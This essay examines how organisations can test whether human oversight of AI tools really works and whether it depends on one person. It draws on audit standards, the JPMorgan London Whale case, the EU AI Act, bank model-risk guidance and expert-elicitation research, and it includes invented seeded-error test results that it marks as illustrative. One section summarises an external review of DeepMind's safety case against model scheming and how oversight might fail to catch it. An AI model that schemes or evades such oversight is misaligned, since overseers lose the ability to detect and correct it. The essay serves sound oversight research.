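Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for years. They examine a company's controls, the steps it takes to prevent or detect errors in its accounts. Some controls are automatic, but others consist of a manager reading the figures and asking about anything that looks odd. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for auditing these controls. The rules concern financial reporting, so they apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

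The PCAOB's *AS 2201* separates the design of a control from its operation. An auditor first asks whether the control would catch serious errors if a competent person with enough authority carried it out as intended. The auditor then asks whether that happens in practice. The standard ranks four ways of testing a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. asking people about it
2. watching them do it
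3. inspecting the documents it produces
4. performing it again independently

An interview alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. The standard also says that concluding a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding it is working.

Auditors often begin with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question people at the important steps. Hutchins traced information around a ship's bridge in a similar way, but an auditor is looking for places where an error could arise and nothing would stop it.

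PCAOB inspectors frequently found faults in how auditors applied these rules, and in October 2013 the board's staff issued Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 in response. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), whose members are audit firms, summarises the alert in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013). According to the summary, checking that a manager signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. The auditor has to learn how the manager decides what to investigate and what the manager then does about it. The main points would apply to the claims desk as follows.

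| What the auditor needs to understand | Question for the claims supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| Criteria for investigation | How odd must a triage score look before she rechecks it? |
| Steps to investigate and resolve a difference | When does she open the form, ring the adjuster or contact the supplier, and how does the matter end? |
| Information used in the review | Does she start from the original form or from text that a tool extracted? |
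| Competence and authority | Would she recognise the error, and can she hold back the letter? |
| Frequency and consistency | Does she do this for every faxed form, even on a busy day? |

The criteria matter because even a diligent review can be too coarse to catch errors. Suppose a manager at the insurer compares each month's payments with the budget and investigates any difference above 5%. If the desk pays 4,000 claims a month at an average of €1,500, the payments total €6 million and the threshold is €300,000. The desk could wrongly pay 200 average claims in a month without triggering an investigation. The manager's monthly signatures would show that the reviews were done, but the reviews could not catch a misread date.

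CAQ also says that auditors can't infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control itself. In the same way, the insurer can't treat a year without complaints as proof that its oversight works. If a reviewer relies on a report that software produced, CAQ says the auditor must test whether the report is accurate and complete. At the claims desk, that means testing the document reader as well as the person who reads its output.

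*AS 2201* requires an auditor to gather more evidence about a riskier control. Factors that affect the risk include reliance on an individual, changes in key staff and the amount of judgement involved. The standard generally treats automated controls as less risky, provided the company manages its software properly. But it dates from 2007, and that assumption poorly fits a triage model that changes with each supplier update.

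The PCAOB accepts that some controls leave no documents, and that in a smaller company an auditor may get enough evidence by combining interviews with observation, informal records and re-performance. So the supervisor's lack of notes would not be an automatic failure under these rules.

Her unwritten knowledge also makes parts of her review hard to repeat. An auditor can easily compare dates with faxed forms, but judging whether a letter suits a bereaved customer takes a similar feel for letters, and she may be the only person at this insurer who has it. The strongest test on the list is therefore hardest to carry out where the insurer depends on her most. Planted errors partly avoid this problem, because the person marking the test already knows the answers.

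Auditors face the same questions about their own work. A second auditor reviews the main judgements in each audit, and CAQ notes that this reviewer's records must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the reviewer did. But the PCAOB reported in December 2013 that in a number of audits, the reviewer had missed a deficiency they should have found, so expertise and a prescribed procedure were evidently not enough to ensure that reviewers found deficiencies.

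### A review that noticed the problem and approved it anyway

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default. The bank's task force later investigated, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) quotes the task force's report at length. The case did not involve AI, but it shows how a bank's experts can record a sensible doubt about a model and still approve it.

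The bank set its risk limits using a measure called value at risk (VaR). A 95% VaR of $100 million means the bank expects to lose less than $100 million on 95% of ordinary days. In mid-January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million. The bank raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time it expected to approve a new model that would calculate a lower VaR for the same trades.

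An internal Model Review Group, which had to approve the new model, noted that staff calculated VaR by hand on spreadsheets and that this was "error prone" and "not easily scalable". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's description of someone copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to the next. The reviewers approved the model on 30 January on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office never did. The reviewers had set no deadline, and nobody checked whether the work had been done.

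The bank relied on the model's creator, Patrick Hagan, to run it. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he never received enough money to build a database, so he entered data into several spreadsheets every trading day, which often took hours. He did not notice that the results were faulty until April or May.

One fault was a calculation error that, according to the task force, probably halved the model's estimate of volatility (how much prices move) and so lowered VaR. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website, says a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The website is a weak source, but its explanation fits the task force's estimate, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change of one percentage point is 40% of the average (2.5) but 20% of the sum (5).

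To catch possible problems, the bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences. This time the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results, and they did little testing against past data because the office lacked the data. The new model put the office's VaR at $66 million on a day when the old one put it at $132 million. By 6 April, the new model gave $68 million and the old one $192 million. Hagan later said he was "very surprised" by the initial drop.

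The large difference didn't prove that the new model was wrong, since a better model might have given a lower figure, but it was a reason to investigate. People at the bank had instead looked forward to it. Before the approval, they had predicted in emails that the figure would fall by 44%, and a senior trader had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

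Anyone who asked whether a review had taken place would have found a formal approval. Anyone who looked more closely would also have found the doubts about the spreadsheets and the unfinished plan to automate them. That record later helped investigators reconstruct what had gone wrong, but it didn't prevent the losses because nobody was responsible for acting on it. The bank also sent copies of internal emails about the model to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which asked no questions at the time. After the losses, a senior examiner called the bank's implementation of the model "shocking".

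We can't tell how much of the $6 billion loss the formula caused. The bank also failed to lower the office's limit when it adopted the new model, and the office tripled the face value of its portfolio in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, though the amount at risk was much smaller. JPMorgan told the Senate investigators that it hadn't changed the model to let traders take more risk. The investigators disagreed with the bank about its motive for rushing the approval. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, testified that the new model had allowed more risk and contributed to the losses.

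### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers outside a company usually have less to work with than JPMorgan's did. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a document that Google DeepMind had published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's case concerned scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

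1. The oversight that companies normally apply to their employees is enough to stop all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.
2. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans. It would also need to understand its own situation.
3. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both abilities.

Human oversight supports the first two steps, so the argument depends on what that oversight consists of.

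The review team had six members, with expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Everyone read the document alone before discussing it, to avoid settling too quickly on a shared view. Two members then checked every step of the argument for "defeaters", or reasons it might fail. The team also worked out for itself how the model could cause harm, weighed DeepMind's evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, each arguing against an important part of the safety case.

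In one counter-case, reviewers objected that DeepMind's document didn't adequately specify "what the oversight regime actually consists of in operational terms". DeepMind said its case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell which teams would use the model, what for, or who would check its work. They also didn't know whether "internal" meant a limited group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They doubted the comparison between AI systems and employees, because AI systems work faster, may make the same mistake in many places at once, and can produce more than people can realistically review.

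DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the first step "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to conceal anything. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because the reviewers defined severe harm as at least 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or a loss above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that $1 billion threshold.

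DeepMind had itself identified several weaknesses related to the oversight objection. According to the review, DeepMind considered them important but maintained that its safety case would hold in the near future. It clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests.

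The objection doesn't show that oversight at DeepMind was poor. The company may have had detailed procedures that it left out of the document. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind used the document to decide on deployment or wrote it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if it was research, but outsiders can't give a company credit for procedures they have never seen. The review recommends that companies at least state when confidential evidence exists, explain what it supports, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

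The insurer could be just as vague by writing "A human reviews all AI-drafted letters". An outsider could test a more specific version: "If the form came by fax, the supervisor checks the accident date against the original form before the letter goes out. She can hold any letter, and only she can release it."

### Testing whether the reviewer can really judge

Even a specific description may not match what happens. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (July 2026) warn that an organisation can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what its AI systems recommend. They point to reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is, but an auditor could check whether reviewers at the claims desk lack any of the three.

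The auditor could test whether the supervisor has enough time by adding a claim that takes ten minutes to check properly and seeing whether she spends ten minutes on it. She has 200 claims to check in eight hours, so she would have to take the extra time from about three others. The auditor could test whether she has the evidence she needs by asking her to produce the original form for a few random claims. If she can't open the form, she has little chance of catching a misread date, however experienced she is. The auditor could test her authority by looking at what happened to the last 20 letters she held back. If a manager released most of them without answering her objection, she has little power to stop a letter.

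Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that people making high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. The supervisor couldn't do this for every claim, because even 30 seconds of writing on each would take 100 minutes a day. She could do it for letters she holds back and for ten approved claims chosen at random. The approvals would add only about five minutes. An auditor would then have some of her reasons for approving claims as well as for stopping them. But people can write convincing reasons after the fact, so the auditor would still need to find out whether she catches errors.

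### A seeded-error test at the claims desk

The following test and its results are invented for illustration. The insurer wants to know how many errors the supervisor catches, how many a deputy would catch in her place, and whether written notes would help the deputy.

A colleague who doesn't work at the desk takes old claims with known answers, introduces 40 errors into the tools' outputs, and mixes these claims with ordinary ones. The colleague keeps a private list of the errors. If an affected claim gets through, the colleague stops it before the insurer pays it or sends the letter. The mix matters because a person who finds an error in every third claim will probably start looking harder. If 2% of the claims contain planted errors, the test takes 2,000 claims, or ten working days for each person.

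| Person tested | Errors caught | Share caught | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| Deputy without notes | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22% to 50% |
| Deputy with notes | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45% to 74% |

The supervisor catches 20 more errors than the deputy does without notes. The deputy catches 10 more with notes than without them, so the notes appear to close half the gap.

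The results could partly reflect luck in which 40 errors the colleague happened to plant, and the confidence intervals measure how much. The notes raise the share of errors caught by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 46 points. They close about half of the gap, but that share could be anywhere from about 10% to 85%. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that the deputy with notes did better for reasons other than luck, but "half" is only a rough estimate. To make the intervals about half as wide, the insurer would need four times as many errors, which at the same rate would take each person 40 working days.

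These figures treat each error as a separate draw from a large pool of similar errors. They don't allow for differences between people. If the insurer tested two deputies, the one with notes might have been better at the job. If it tested the same deputy twice, practice could explain some of the improvement. A better design would use several clerks, give each one notes for half the claims, and have some start with notes and others without.

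The insurer also has to count false alarms, because a deputy who held back every claim would catch all 40 errors but stop the desk's work.

The total can also hide what the notes are good for. Suppose the colleague planted ten errors of each type:

| Type of error | Supervisor | Deputy without notes | Deputy with notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread date on a faxed form | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong detail that two tools repeat | 9 | 2 | 7 |
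| Wrong triage score after an update | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Letter that reads wrongly | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 14 | 24 |

In this version, the notes almost close the gap for faxed dates but don't narrow it for letters. The insurer could give the deputy the faxed forms now but would still depend on the supervisor for the letters. The evidence is weak because there were only ten errors of each type. Someone who misses a quarter of misread dates on average would catch all ten about 6% of the time.

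Somebody also has to decide which letters are wrong. If the supervisor decides, the test measures agreement with her, so she will do well. The colleague could instead use old letters that customers complained about, or ask several experienced adjusters to judge the letters independently.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Whoever designs the test would probably ask the supervisor what tends to go wrong at the desk. That gives her an advantage on the test, and if she also wrote the notes, it makes them look more helpful than they are. The notes and the planted errors would come from the same list, so a deputy could do well on the test and still miss every error that isn't on the list.

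The DeepMind reviewers ran into a similar limit. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether they would expect it more if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false, the comparison behind the likelihood ratio. They gave verbal ratings, partly because numerical probabilities would have been too subjective. They rated the test results as moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked certain abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. Similarly, a score of 34 out of 40 is good evidence about errors like those 40, but weaker evidence about the errors the next version of the letter-writing assistant will make.

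The insurer can make the test less predictable by drawing errors from complaints, reopened claims and other insurers' experience, and by asking someone who hasn't seen the notes to choose the errors. *AS 2201* similarly requires financial auditors to vary their tests from year to year. It also requires auditors who test a control partway through the year to decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. The insurer would face a similar decision after a supplier's update.

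The insurer should also recheck a random sample of claims that the supervisor has already approved, since this can reveal errors that nobody planted. If 1% of approved claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore suggest that fewer than 1% of approved claims contain an error the checker can recognise. At 4,000 claims a month, almost 40 decisions could still be wrong.

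Whoever does the rechecking should start with the original form and decide before looking at the tools' outputs, which may all repeat the same misread date.

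## What do laws and AI companies' own rules require?

An insurer that plants errors to test its claims supervisor does so voluntarily. Few rules would require it to find out whether she is the only person who can do the job. EU lawmakers have focused on ensuring that somebody oversees a risky AI system and that the system keeps logs. An insurer could meet both requirements with one irreplaceable supervisor. Financial regulators have come closer to addressing the problem by asking whether someone unfamiliar with a model could understand it, or whether a new manager could take over from the last one.

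### When the EU's rules start to apply

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the articles on logs, human oversight and the choice of overseers.

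If a supplier puts a system on the market before the relevant date, these duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that buys a high-risk scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet the Act's oversight duties, as long as the supplier makes only minor updates. Minor updates can still change which cases a model gets wrong, so the claims supervisor rechecks a batch of scores after each one.

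The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably would not apply to the claims desk. Annex III covers insurers that use AI to assess risks or set prices for life and health cover, and the desk's tools do neither. Article 4 already requires organisations that use AI at work to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the 2026 regulation softened this duty, and employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A short course for the supervisor might well be enough, and the insurer would not have to train a deputy.

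The high-risk articles are still worth trying out on the desk, because other organisations with a similar arrangement will have to follow them.

### Logs and stop buttons

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the rule on logs. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. The duty applies to each system separately. At the claims desk, the document reader, the triage model and the letter-writing assistant would each have a log, but the spreadsheet would not need one because it isn't an AI system. The spreadsheet is the only place where the results come together, so the logs would miss the step where the supervisor compares them.

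Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who checked the results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera footage. If the same names appear beside every match, a reviewer has reason to ask who else could do the work. Article 12 does not require names for other high-risk systems, so for those it would neither reveal nor forbid dependence on one person.

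Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months of logs may not be enough to explain an overseer's habits. If the supervisor began to distrust faxed dates after an incident three years ago, the insurer could lawfully have deleted the logs of that incident.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

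- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

This could make the desk less dependent on its supervisor. A provider that knows its document reader misreads faxed dates should tell its customers, so a new clerk would know too. But each provider is responsible only for its own system. The company that makes the letter-writing assistant may not know that this insurer feeds it text from another company's document reader. Nobody has to write down that both tools can give the same wrong date, which is the warning a newcomer is least likely to work out alone.

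### The two-person check

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in only one case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this an "enhanced human oversight requirement". One of the two may be the person operating the system.

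This rule does forbid dependence on one person, at least for each decision. Suppose a casino uses such a system to spot banned gamblers and has only two trained verifiers. If one resigns, the casino can't act on any match until it finds a replacement. But an insurer whose only deputy resigned could carry on as usual and might not notice the risk until the supervisor left as well.

A second verifier may not know what the first one knows. One may have learned that the camera by the entrance produces false matches at dusk, while the other has only completed the training course. Both could confirm the same false match, or the expert could catch every error while the other just agreed. If the expert left and another trained person took the job, the casino would still comply but might start throwing out the wrong people.

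The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Does a competent overseer need a deputy?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If this applied to the claims desk, the insurer would have to officially assign the supervisor the job she took on informally, and make sure she had the power to hold back a letter. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it doesn't stop the insurer from assigning her alone.

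An authority could still argue that the insurer needs a competent deputy, because the duty to have a competent overseer continues while the supervisor is on holiday. The insurer could reply that it switches the tools off while she is away. If it leaves them on, an inspector could easily discover the dependence on her from its holiday rota. Article 26 is among the provisions on which the 2026 regulation says the Commission is to issue guidelines, and the Commission could settle the question there.

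IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what should make them intervene, whom they should alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This advice is not legally binding, but an insurer that followed it would find out whether anyone besides the supervisor could write down what should make her intervene.

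The Act contains something like a handover rule, but it applies between companies. If a second company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by substantially modifying it, the amended Article 25 generally requires the first provider to explain the system's "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. The Act places no such duty on an overseer who resigns, although their successor needs much the same information.

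Article 26 treats banks and insurers as meeting their duty to monitor a high-risk system if they follow the EU's governance rules for financial firms. Following American or British financial rules doesn't meet that duty, but those rules show what a regulator can ask for.

### Could a stranger understand the model?

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use to estimate risks and prices. The guidance called for documentation "sufficiently detailed so that parties unfamiliar with a model can understand" how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions (OCC, 2011). A bank could test this fairly easily by asking someone from another department to read the document and explain when the model shouldn't be used.

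The regulators also said that people who know a model well "may not appreciate" the value of writing such documents, so banks should give them an incentive to do so. The insurer might have to do the same for its supervisor.

JPMorgan approved the risk model that its creator ran by hand on several spreadsheets even though good guidance had been in place for almost ten months.

The regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still mentions continuity but drops the test of whether someone unfamiliar with the model could understand it.

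| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard for documentation | Someone unfamiliar with the model can understand it | "Adequate" |
| Reason to document | Continuity, compliance, and tracking recommendations and exceptions | Continuity, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing faulty models |
| Getting people to write it | Banks should provide incentives | No equivalent |
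| List of the bank's models | Includes the names of people responsible for development and validation | Includes enough information to understand the risks |

The new guidance is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, presents it as a move to a risk-based approach. This has some merit, because a bank may have many minor models that don't need a manual. But a general call for adequate documentation gives a reviewer less basis for objecting when the only expert insists that the notes are good enough.

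The 2026 guidance also excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a large US bank had a desk with the same four tools, the guidance would probably cover the triage model. It would exclude the spreadsheet, and the letter-writing assistant if it uses generative AI. The document reader might not be covered either, since it produces text rather than numerical estimates. The bank would have to decide for itself how to govern most of the tools its supervisor oversees.

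Two ideas in the guidance would still help if the bank chose to apply them to the whole desk. The first is that banks should look at how models depend on one another and whether they share data. A reviewer who did this might discover, without the supervisor's help, that two tools read the same extracted text.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get things changed. If the bank found nobody qualified to challenge the supervisor's judgement, it would learn how much it depended on her.

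### Handing over a senior manager's job

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has rules on handovers when a senior manager leaves. Under its handbook as it stood in 2025, banks, insurers and some other large firms had to take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager all the information they could reasonably expect to need to do the job effectively. Firms also had to have a policy for doing this and keep records of the steps they took.

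The FCA's guidance said that handover material should be practical, include judgement and opinion as well as facts and figures, and help the newcomer decide what to deal with first. The interviews with software developers suggested that overseers leave similar information out of their notes. A claims supervisor who followed the guidance would write that the triage model has been unreliable since its last update, even if she couldn't yet prove it.

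The FCA expected the departing manager to contribute, for example by writing a handover note, but accepted this would sometimes be impractical. A manager who dies suddenly can't write a note, and one who leaves after a dispute may not want to. A firm that records nothing until someone resigns is therefore poorly protected against the most damaging departures.

The rule also applies only to senior managers. The insurer's head of operations might receive an excellent handover note that describes the claims desk as running smoothly, while the supervisor, several levels below, could leave the same week without explaining any of her five habits. The FCA's approach would help the desk only if the insurer extended it to people at any rank whose knowledge is hard to replace. Adding the old US standard would be useful, because a firm can take reasonable steps to prepare a handover and still produce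 notes that the successor doesn't understand.

### Who decides at an AI company?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have their own policies on who may approve a model. These policies may not identify the person whose knowledge oversight depends on, because the person who makes a decision may not be the one who knows the most about it, and may be much easier to replace. At the insurer, the head of claims may have sole authority to switch off the triage model, even though only the supervisor knows how it fails. If the head of claims resigned, the insurer could give that authority to someone else the same afternoon.

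Companies revise these policies often, and the versions compared here date from 2025. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the most prominent role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer oversaw the policy, approved decisions about training and releasing models, received reports of possible violations, and made judgement calls about what the policy meant.

The officer made the largest decisions jointly with the chief executive. Staff first had to write a report on the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities, and a second report on its safeguards if it needed stronger ones. The officer and the chief executive decided whether the evidence was good enough, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members. Anthropic also planned to have outsiders check about once a year whether it had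 followed its main procedures.

A new officer could learn a good deal about past decisions from these reports. The previous officer's judgements about what the policy meant would be harder to recover unless that officer had recorded the reasons. The role has changed hands once, when Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in 2024, but outsiders can't tell from this how much knowledge passed between them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the officer's duties and the records the policy requires may now differ.

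OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied more on groups. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. The framework called for a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned review to internal councils. A model that reached a specified level of dangerous capability could go on general release only after the appropriate body found the safety case adequate.

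| | Who reviewed the evidence in 2025 | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, with advice from other staff | The same two people |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | The appropriate council |

Naming one officer makes it clearer who has to answer for a mistake, while giving decisions to a group lets more people hear the reasons and explain them later. Under either arrangement, the knowledge behind those decisions may not be shared. For example, all six members of a committee might rely on the one specialist who knows that a certain test gives misleading results when a model refuses to answer. The policy may not mention that specialist, even though losing them could do more harm than replacing the whole committee.

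Records of reasoning matter most when someone who shaped the documents leaves. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, according to Digital Market Reports. His successor would benefit from knowing why earlier reports treated some evidence as strong and some as weak. His resignation is not evidence that OpenAI lost this knowledge, since colleagues may share it and the company may have recorded it well.

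### The White House deadlines

Companies' own policies may soon face more outside scrutiny in the United States. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on dates for carrying out the AI accord they signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

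| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The wording on the board committee is weaker still, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

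A team is a better start than a single overseer, and an outside auditor has less reason than a colleague to take the team's competence on trust. But a team of ten can still have a truck factor of one, and none of the five commitments covers what happens when a member leaves. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to measure the controls against.

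The auditors could use that month to find out who understands the existing controls. They might ask each safety team to investigate an old alert without its most experienced member.

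## How can an overseer's judgement be drawn out and recorded?

Experts leave a lot out when they describe their own work, usually without noticing, so the insurer would probably get an incomplete account if it asked the claims supervisor to write down how she checks the tools. Elicitation means drawing out and recording what an expert knows. An interviewer can take the supervisor back through a real decision, a statistician can infer her rule from hundreds of past decisions, or an AI model can read those decisions and describe what they have in common. Hardly anyone has tried these methods on people who oversee AI, so most of the evidence comes from studies of surgeons, fire commanders, clinicians and maths tutors.

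### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, measured how much experts omit when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three experts teaching it at the University of Southern California and compared the teaching with a reference list of 46 steps, built partly from detailed interviews with three other surgeons.

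| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out while teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained how to perform an action, not just what to do, for only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, the same three experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. With good questions, they described about 11 more steps but still left out about 15.

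This is a very small study of one operation, and the shares depend on the list of steps. The true share of omitted steps is higher if the list lacks a step that no surgeon thought to mention, and lower if it includes one surgeon's personal preferences. The researchers attribute the omissions to practice, which makes steps automatic, so experts no longer think about them. That seems likely to apply to the supervisor too. She might write that she checks doubtful dates but leave out how she decides that a date is doubtful.

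### Going back over one real decision

The critical decision method is an interview about a single incident. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in studies of fire commanders, who seldom compared options. According to *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a commander typically recognises a situation as familiar, thinks of the usual response, and perhaps imagines carrying it out. One commander, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered a harness and saw that it wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt and used it, without ever comparing the three.

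If an interviewer asked that commander for the pros and cons of each option, he might well oblige by making up a comparison. It is safer to ask what he saw and what he expected to happen. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes through the incident:

1. **Choose a real incident.** The expert must have made the decision personally. They tell the story from start to finish with as little interruption as possible. Klein's team preferred incidents from the previous three months in which a less experienced person might have failed.
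2. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back, the expert corrects it, and together they mark the points where it could have gone another way.
3. **Probe each decision.** The interviewer asks what the expert was looking at, what they were trying to achieve, what else they considered, and whether the case reminded them of an earlier one.
4. **Ask "what if?"** The interviewer changes the facts and asks what the expert would have done then, or what a novice would have done.

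At the claims desk, the supervisor's hardest habit to explain is her sense that a letter reads wrongly. The following invented example shows how that sense might be drawn out and recorded.

| Pass | Interviewer's question | Supervisor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | Which letter did you hold back that a new clerk would have sent? | One approving €8,000 for a water leak. It just read wrongly. |
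| Timeline | You read the draft, opened the form and rang the adjuster. Is that right? | Not quite. I looked up the customer's last email before I opened the form. |
| Cues | What were you looking at when you stopped? | The letter thanked him for reporting the leak promptly, and I remembered he'd been abroad for six weeks. |
| Alternatives | What else could you have done? | Deleted the sentence and sent the letter. But I thought the assistant might have the wrong date for the leak. |
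| What if? | What would have changed your decision? | If he'd never mentioned the trip, I'd have sent it. |

The adjuster then confirmed that the leak had started before the policy did. "It just read wrongly" has become advice that a clerk could follow, which is to check the file whenever a polite phrase in a letter states a fact. The last answer also shows that the supervisor caught the error only by remembering one email. The insurer could put customers' earlier emails next to the draft so that nobody has to remember them.

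The interviewer won't learn all her reasons for holding letters back from one letter, so they would have to repeat this with perhaps ten. In a related method that Brown and colleagues describe, the interviewer asks whether the expert's own judgement has ever contradicted what the equipment indicated. This question suits AI oversight very well, although it is older than today's AI tools.

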